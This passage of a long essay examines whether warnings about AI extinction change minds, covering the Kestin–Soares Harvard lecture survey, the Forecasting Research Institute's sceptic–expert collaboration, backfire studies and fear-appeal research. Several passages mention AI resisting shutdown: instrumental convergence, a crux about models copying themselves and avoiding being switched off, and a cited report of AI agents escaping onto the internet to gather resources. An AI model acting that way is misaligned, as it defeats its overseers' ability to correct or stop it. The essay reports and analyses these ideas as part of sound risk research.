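Kestin and Soares then talked for about 35 minutes. Kestin asked Soares to explain his case, but also raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better placed to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

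Before and after all this, attendees answered an anonymous survey on their phones or other devices. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also reported how confident they were in that answer and whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction.

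Kestin and Soares could match the two sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people there. The average probability, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, larger than the online poll's 1.07 but well below 3. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Agreement with the extinction statement could not rise much, since 93% already agreed, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

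The change depended heavily on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised | Same | Lowered | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| All | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

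The bottom row includes one person who had heard nothing at all and whose estimate rose.

The ranges make individual changes look too big or too small. Somebody who went from 59% to 61% counts as having moved 20 points, while somebody who went from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged. The 54 people who stayed in the same range may include some who became noticeably more worried.

### What 3,734 to 1 means

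Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734:1 for the upward shift. They leave out the 54 people whose answers stayed the same and compare two accounts of the other 35. On one account, a person whose answer changed was equally likely to go up or down. On the other, the probability of going up was 29/35, exactly the share who did. The calculation is

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

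The second account has an unfair advantage, because Kestin and Soares chose its rate after seeing the answers. No other rate could have fitted them better. Someone who expected an upward shift but didn't know how strong it would be could instead treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible beforehand and average over them. That gives

2³⁵ / (36 × 1,623,160) ≈ 590

where 1,623,160 is the number of ways to choose which 6 of the 35 people went down. The evidence is about six times weaker on this reckoning, and still strong. For the 15 people who had heard only a little, the same correction takes the reported 512:1 down to about 51:1.

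The 1.3 above measures how far the average listener's estimate moved, whereas ratios like the 590 measure how sure an observer can be that the upward movement wasn't due to chance. With a very large audience, such a ratio could be enormous even if each listener's estimate barely moved.

Neither ratio, 3,734 or 590, helps to distinguish a real change of mind from a demand effect, in which people give the answers they think are wanted. If an audience that only wanted to be agreeable would be as likely to produce 29 rises and 6 falls as one that had changed its mind, then the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, and the result favors neither.

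### Belief or courtesy

Kestin and Soares think many of the changes were real updates. People whose probabilities rose also tended to become more confident in them (a correlation of 0.29), which Kestin and Soares interpret as a gain in clarity. But people who want to please a speaker might raise both their probability and their confidence, and an hour of discussion could make anyone feel better informed. Confidence rose across the audience, including among people whose probability didn't change.

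The table is better evidence that the arguments had an effect. People who already know an argument have already taken it into account, so hearing it again should change their views little, which is roughly what the table shows. Courtesy could produce a similar pattern, because people give up weakly held opinions more easily. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so someone whose view had just changed a lot may have decided in retrospect that they had known very little.

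The survey's anonymity reduces the pressure to please, and respondents in general seem rather bad at giving researchers what they want. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five studies with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average this made no difference, and even paying people to give the expected answer didn't reliably work. But these were online surveys, which remove the subtle cues researchers give off when they deal with people directly, the main source of demand effects in laboratories. At Harvard, both researchers were on stage, one of them had just spent an hour arguing for a high number, and the audience answered in the same hall, so answering out of courtesy is a more serious worry there than in the online poll.

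Asking the same question twice is probably a smaller problem than it looks. A common worry is that people try to stay consistent with their first answer, which would hide some real changes. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments on 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether they asked each person for an opinion once or twice. Asking twice made the measured effects slightly smaller. But all six experiments had a control group, and the Harvard poll had no group that heard a different lecture, so some of the rise there could have come simply from thinking about extinction for an hour.

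Dropout could have distorted the result, since bored or irritated listeners are more likely to leave early or skip the second survey. Forty people answered only the first survey. To cancel the upward trend, 23 of them would have had to lower their estimates, with none raising them. Only 6 of the 89 people who answered both surveys lowered theirs, so dropout probably doesn't explain the direction of the change, but it could have inflated the size. If all forty had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

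Self-selection is harder to correct for. The people who came to the evening lecture already put the risk at around 50%, so they were willing to take the idea seriously. By comparison, AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, gave an average answer of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Most of the lecture audience weren't Harvard students, since 64 of the 89 had no university affiliation and only four were undergraduates.

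Before Soares spoke, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave no higher probabilities than people who had heard little. Afterwards, the newcomers gave the higher ones. This pattern ought to trouble advocates, because if arguments like his cause large and lasting changes in belief, people who had heard them years ago might have arrived more worried. Perhaps first impressions fade, or people who keep reading come across good objections. The newcomers who chose to attend may also have been unusually anxious to begin with. A later survey might have shown whether the newcomers' worry lasted, but Kestin and Soares didn't do one.

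### Why the two polls came out differently

Similar proportions of people changed their answer in the two polls, 35% in the main online round and 39% at Harvard. Of those who changed their answer, about 57% raised it online, compared with 83% at Harvard.

The Harvard listeners may have been more receptive because they, unlike the online participants, had chosen the subject. Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap, because the people who knew least at Harvard shifted most, and a random sample of Americans in 2024 presumably included many people who knew very little. Soares also had more evidence to cite by 2026, including the olympiad medals.

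Length may explain much of the difference between the two results. Each online participant read a few lines, while the Harvard audience listened for an hour. Four independent arguments, each with a ratio of 1.07, would together give about 1.3, the same as the whole evening at Harvard. Soares certainly made more than four points, so his listeners may have been no easier to persuade per argument than the people online, or even a bit harder.

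A live exchange lets listeners ask about what bothers them, and it gives them a person to be polite to. Both would raise their answer in the second poll. Soares could also reply to each objection Kestin raised at Harvard, whereas the first online round ended with the objections.

At a public debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the claim at the start and 64% at the end, though 92% had said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system had broken down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and an unknown number of people replied. We can therefore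 infer almost nothing about who won from the three-point change.

The three-point fall in the yes vote is a net change, so it doesn't show that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, as the organiser, Munk Debates (2023), reported. The yes vote would also have fallen by three points if 20% of the audience had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes.

The estimates rose when Soares answered the objections, fell when nobody did, and hardly changed when opponents pressed them. This is roughly what O'Keefe's pooled experiments would suggest, but the three audiences differed in so many other ways that the match may be a coincidence. To test this, a researcher could show the recording that Kestin and Soares put online to a random sample of Americans, cut Soares's replies to the objections for half of them, and ask both halves for their estimates again a month later.

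## Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

An evening's lecture may be too short to convince a sceptic. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice given sceptics and believers months to argue.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Specialists and superforecasters estimated the dangers humanity faces this century. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually about world events in the next year or two. Participants worked together and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

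Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. By the time he wrote this in July 2023, the institute had already run a second project with fewer people and a single subject.

### Eleven against eleven

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the second attempt, which ran through April and May 2023. They call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work out together where they disagree and what evidence would change each one's mind. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The institute expected the eleven concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers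 and generalists who knew about AI, to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century. Everyone then argued on a private forum and had an hour-long video call with an opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

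The sceptics and worried experts were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
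| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 5 | 4 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0 | 6 |

Another sceptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the forecasts don't clearly show that they became more worried.

Eight weeks of argument did not supply evidence strong enough to move a sceptic from a forecast of 0.10% to the worried experts' 25%. That move, from odds of 1:999 to 1:3, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333, which is more than five independent pieces with a ratio of 3 each would provide.

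Even when forecasts did change, the debate had little to do with it. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the growing response to AI from governments and the public after GPT-4 came out that spring. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because most of the field's leading figures had just signed a public warning, which seemed to show that people were listening. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, a fifth now thought an AI takeover that stopped short of existential catastrophe was more likely, and the sixth gave no reason. No comparison group followed the news without debating, so nobody can say exactly how much the discussion contributed.

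The institute had also picked sceptics who were likely to be hard to persuade, since they had already taken part in one persuasion tournament and still put the risk below 1% afterwards. Someone who has never heard the case might shift more. Still, informed opponents seldom change each other's minds on any subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some updating, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Warnings about extinction may therefore be no worse at changing informed minds than other arguments.

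### Understanding without agreement

These sceptics disagreed openly, giving tiny probabilities and reasoning that their opponents could read. Moderators had to step in a few times when the forum turned combative.

Participants also understood the arguments they rejected. In a closing survey, they named the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, both groups wrote that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that theory deserves limited weight without real examples. The sceptics described the concerned group's case equally well, citing the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of giving an AI safe goals and the pressure on companies to be careless. Several also mentioned "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being shut down. One sceptic, whom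 Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, even complained on the concerned group's behalf of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

Rosenberg and colleagues count these summaries as moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with each other. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

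Other research on this point conflicts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety worried least. But people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it, so their doubt may have come before their lack of knowledge. In the 2022 tournament, participants also predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)* reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for the fifth who were worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. If predicting people well is a sign of understanding them, the participants who understood their opponents best were the least worried. But people with ordinary opinions may also find other people's opinions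 easier to guess.

None of the sceptics' main objections concerned being asked to save the world. But they had been asked for arguments, so irritation at the tone might not have come up. Several also found their own forecasts alarming. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the right policy would be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as for a 25% chance. An advocate who wanted only this sceptic's support for precautions would not need to change the sceptic's forecast.

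### Events that would change their minds

Perhaps the two sides expected different things from the next few years. To find out, the institute asked them for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's mind about the larger question. A good crux needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect, so a question about an event that would terrify everybody but almost certainly won't happen is a poor one.

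The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. Forecasters spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the best, estimating how likely the event was by 2030 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. They spent about an hour on each of four others. Six of the questions made no difference to the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

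For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know what superforecasters would think, and the concerned group wanted to know about five well-known researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned forecast would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their forecasts. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that if they weren't convincing now, they might not be convincing after changing their minds either. A warning from an alignment researcher is therefore less likely to persuade these sceptics, however it is phrased.

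The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

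| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR concludes yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

A yes would drive the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A no would bring them closer. To weigh the two outcomes, the researchers combined the forecasters' probabilities of a yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds:

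√(0.15/0.85 × 0.315/0.685) ≈ 0.285, which is a probability of about 22.2%

The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

That is one point narrower than before. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at about 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, find that it shrinks by 5.35%, and apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap. By either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would remain after resolving the best crux they found.

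Even this small narrowing depends on whose probabilities you use. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7, because Yael's two possible future forecasts have to average out to the present one. A person who expected to be less worried later ought to be less worried already. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9, because Blake thinks a no is more likely than Yael does and so expects Yael to be reassured.

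By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Sceptics could still change their minds. If METR concluded yes, the median sceptical forecast would rise tenfold to 1%, but the median sceptic thought this conclusion had only a 1% chance of happening.

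All these figures rely on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. Forecasters have much less of a track record at this than at ordinary predictions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI programs now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

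The groups disagreed much less about the long run. Both expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. Sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years by causing extinction, halving the population or making life miserable for most people.

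The two groups disagreed about timing. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over centuries. The median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

The very strict definition of existential catastrophe explained some of the original gap, but not most of it. Even for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1% and the worried experts' was 32%. The groups disagreed about whether powerful AI would acquire goals that led it to kill everyone, whether it could manage this, and whether society would react in time. Advocates who spend most of a conversation arguing that AI will become powerful are arguing for something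 these sceptics already believe.

### Long chains of argument

The remaining hypothesis was that the groups' worldviews differed on more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly concludes that the two camps differ mainly over forecasts, causes and what intelligence and control are, and much less over morals.

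The groups also disagreed about how much to trust an argument with many steps. If catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 75% probability once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. If each step has a 25% probability instead, the result is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The step probabilities are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians. A disagreement that looks manageable at each step can therefore produce forecasts more than 200 times apart. One concerned participant argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right, in which case the same multiplication lowers the probability of survival. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which outcome a person treats as the default.

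A sceptic can have good reasons for refusing to follow such a chain. Blake quoted a researcher who admitted that most fields can check their theories by observation or mathematics, but that AI risk research can do neither. In such a field, it is reasonable to adopt what Alexander calls epistemic learned helplessness and give an argument no weight, however convincing it sounds. The sceptics applied a milder form of this policy, since they named in advance the observations that would shift their views, which a friend who is merely being kind has no need to do.

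A policy of ignoring every theoretical argument also shuts out true warnings. Someone who follows it will stay at 0.1% whether or not the danger is real. Waiting for a demonstration is sensible only if people can recognise dangerous AI while they can still stop it, and the concerned group thought the step from powerful AI to dangerous superintelligence might be quick. A mistake about extinction could not be corrected, whereas someone who wrongly dismisses a theory of ancient chronology loses very little.

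The reply shows that the policy has a drawback, but it doesn't help a listener tell true warnings from false ones, and that difficulty was the reason for adopting the policy. The reply works better as an argument for action, since a sceptic may keep a low probability and still support precautions because the stakes are high. The sceptics named this among the best arguments for concern much more often than the concerned group did. An advocate who wants to change sceptics' beliefs would probably do best to offer predictions they can check before it is too late.

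### How the forecasts have fared

In the tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected this in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Across 38 tournament questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, covering climate and other subjects as well as AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress.

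In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts from the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

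Worried forecasters have erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. The assumption that the world changes slowly has therefore held up well for the economy, even though it failed badly for AI capabilities.

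The sceptics' other mistakes in 2023 don't show that they were wrong about extinction. They had already granted that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. They had also considered whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and their median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median forecast was slightly lower if it did than if it didn't. Neither group thought mathematical ability was much evidence of whether an AI would want to kill people or be able to.

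Fast progress should still count as some evidence against the sceptics' view, because several of them had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. How AI systems behave bears more directly on their doubts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that got out onto the internet during 2026 and worked together to acquire resources. That behaviour is much more relevant to the METR question than a mathematical proof is.

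Evidence of this kind could persuade both groups and still leave them further apart. Suppose everyone agrees that the events since 2023 are twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. A sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% should then move to 0.2%, and a concerned expert who put it at 25% should move to 40%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

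## Experiments with articles about extinction

The sceptics in that debate typically spent 80 hours on the subject, whereas most people who come across the idea that AI could end humanity probably spend a minute or two on it, in a news story. One worry is that an alarming story backfires, leaving readers less convinced of the danger than if they had never seen it.

### How backfire became famous

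Much of the worry goes back to an experiment in the fall of 2005, when Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had 130 undergraduates read a mock news story about a speech by President Bush defending the invasion of Iraq. For some students, the story also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. All the students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. Conservatives who read this correction agreed more than conservatives who didn't.

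Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue in their heads against unwelcome news, and that if they argue hard enough, they finish with more reasons for their old opinion than they started with. Similarly, someone who reads that AI will kill everyone and then spends five minutes thinking of reasons it won't might end up less worried.

But the finding rested on very few people. About 32 of the students, a quarter of the total, were right of centre, and perhaps half of those saw the correction. *Processing political misinformation* recounts that when Nyhan and Reifler tried the Iraq correction again in 2006, conservatives' beliefs became more accurate. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) writes that backfire occurred in two of the pair's five experiments. He says that others often took the result to mean that all corrections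 are counterproductive, which it did not show.

In the 2005 experiment, Nyhan and Reifler also tested whether fear of death makes people cling to their existing views, which is one of the reasons Trippenbach and colleagues give for the failure of AI warnings. Before reading the story, some students wrote about the emotions aroused by the thought of their own death and about what would happen to them as they died. The others answered the same questions about watching television. The reminder of death made no significant difference to what the students believed about Iraq, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

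In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) looked for backfire in much larger samples, testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where backfire should be most likely, and found none. In an earlier draft with 8,100 people and 36 issues, the only correction that backfired was again the one about Iraqi weapons. Poynter (2016) reported that a simpler wording of that correction did not backfire.

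Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave people evidence for or against gun control, a higher minimum wage, or the death penalty. The three experiments had 2,122, 1,169 and 686 participants. The one on gun control began about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, during a fierce public argument about guns. Guess and Coppock asked for participants' opinions beforehand to check whether opponents of a policy became more opposed after reading evidence in its favour. Of their 24 estimates, 23 were in the same direction as the evidence. These estimates aren't independent, because the same three groups answered related questions, but widespread backfire would have produced many more exceptions.

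An average can still hide some people who move the wrong way. Suppose an article raises the estimates of 80 readers in every 100 by five points and lowers the other 20 by five. The average rises by

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points

even though the article backfired on a fifth of its readers. Guess and Coppock therefore also checked whether the evidence made people's answers more spread out, as it would in this example. It didn't in the gun control experiment, and there was hardly any sign of it in the one on the death penalty. Answers about the minimum wage did spread out somewhat. That could mean that a few people moved away from the evidence, or only that some moved further towards it than others.

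Nyhan now considers backfire extremely rare and thinks the bigger problem is that corrections wear off. After President Obama released his birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Nyhan also describes studies in which people accept a new fact but keep their opinion, for instance by blaming someone else for it or distrusting its source. In both cases, an advocate would see a listener who agrees and then does nothing.

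These experiments concern facts that readers can check. Readers can more easily disbelieve a forecast of extinction, because nobody can publish a document that settles it. Researchers therefore had to test directly whether warnings about AI backfire.

### Five headlines each

The largest test was designed to examine a different criticism of extinction warnings. Critics often say that these warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Two political scientists, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with three online experiments in February, May and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and the rest British.

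Some participants saw five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

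The table gives the effect of seeing the existential headlines, compared with seeing none. The last column is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. The adjustment is important because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false, about three would still have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance.

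| What people rated | Month | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
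| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

People who read about extinction came to think AI was more capable of causing it, so on this measure the headlines did not backfire on average. The effect was small, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or about 6% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, a shift of the same relative size would have been 0.56 points. The actual shift was 0.31, which could have been chance.

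Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction either. The perceived impact of present harms dropped in May, as the critics would predict, but the drop did not recur in June with a larger sample. People considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

The result is less useful for judging whether anyone was convinced, because the capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. A reader might decide that AI could in principle wipe out humanity and still think it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after February and added the separate questions about likelihood and impact, but all the numerical effects they report for existential risk come from the combined question.

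People also answered immediately after reading, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. Because the control group read nothing, five headlines about any frightening aspect of AI might have had some of the same effect by making people gloomy about it. Participants read news and had no speaker asking them for help, so the experiments can't show whether an appeal to save the world would have made the headlines less convincing. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development, a slightly more demanding test than a rating, but they analysed only the ratings in their article.

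### Experts who liked what they read

AI researchers might react differently from the public because they have their own opinions about the technology. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 experts to rate nine statements about AI risk before and after reading a short passage. Each expert read one of four passages, assigned at random. In the first, Stuart Russell, coauthor of a leading AI textbook, explained why AI might be hard to control. The second came from Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general, and the third was a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman machines.

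Readers generally liked the passages, Russell's most of all. After reading, they were very slightly less inclined to say that people overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should worry about them, but neither shift was statistically significant. The frightening scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article.

So the experts approved of the passages without clearly changing their minds, but Field's survey was too small to show that the passages had no effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, so the difference between two passages has a standard error of

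1.19 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.36

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the survey needed that difference to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or a full point on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after lowers that threshold, but the survey would probably still have missed an effect as small as the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi found.

Some of the experts were blunt when asked what was wrong with the reading. One wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to forecasts made by extending a line on a graph.

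The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, made one of the first attempts to measure how warnings about extinction affect the public. Its 2023 *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys, each of 50 Americans or Dutch people, who estimated the likelihood of human extinction from AI before and after reading an article or watching a video. The Observatory reported that these articles and videos can effectively raise awareness. It counted anyone whose estimate rose as a success, and anyone whose estimate stayed the same or fell as showing no effect.

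The Observatory counted participants who raised their estimates but ignored those who lowered them, so its measure could not show a message backfiring. By that measure, the main round of Grace and Young's poll would have been a 20% success, even though 15% of participants lowered their estimates. The Observatory also did not use a control text, such as Grace and Young's argument about music, so it could not measure how many estimates would have risen anyway.

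### Threat without a remedy

People who expect alarming messages to fail often base that view on a theory about fear. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against a subject that makes them anxious. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they may stop paying attention, become hostile to the person delivering the message, or avoid its content by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat. Several of these reactions could look like polite agreement.

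The leading theory today is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to this model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether what the message recommends would work.

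Frightened people try to control the danger if they see an effective remedy, for example by getting vaccinated. If they see none, they try to control their fear instead, most easily by rejecting or avoiding the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, an experiment on messages about alcohol, treats this choice between danger control and fear control as the model's core assumption.

Extinction from AI looks like a very hard case under this model, because the threat could hardly be more severe and an ordinary reader can do almost nothing about it. The LessWrong commenter thought listeners dismiss the appeal to save the world because it resembles the claims of cults. On Witte's account, they would dismiss it because it frightens them and then asks for something no individual can do. A speaker could then keep the frightening part, as long as they added a specific request that would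 help.

But in Witte's model, only people who have become afraid engage in fear control. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has stopped at the first judgment and has no fear to control. Häggström's friends try to relieve his fear, but what he tells them doesn't seem to frighten them. The model may describe listeners who half believe the warning better than those who doubt it.

### What half a century of fear appeals found

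*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this and several rival theories by pooling 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments date from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois's *There is something to fear* (2015). Each compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

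On average the frightening messages worked, with an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who received the frightening message has about a 58% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. If the public's answers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were as spread out as the experts' in Field's survey, a shift of a quarter of a point would be about 0.2 standard deviations, which would make extinction headlines only a little weaker than the average fear appeal.

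Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguished a strong and a weak version of the claim about efficacy. The strong version is that a frightening message backfires if it says nothing about a remedy. The weak version is that such a message is merely less effective than one that includes a remedy. When they pooled the experiments, the results supported only the weak version, and they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

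They also tested whether a message can be too frightening. In experiments with at least three levels of fear, they found no sign that high fear worked worse than moderate fear. The message mentioned death in 89 of the 248 studies, which gave them a much better test of the theory behind Nyhan and Reifler's writing exercise. The theory predicts, for example, that mentioning death makes a message less effective when following it would mean giving up something that supports people's self-esteem. The results supported none of the three predictions about death that they tested.

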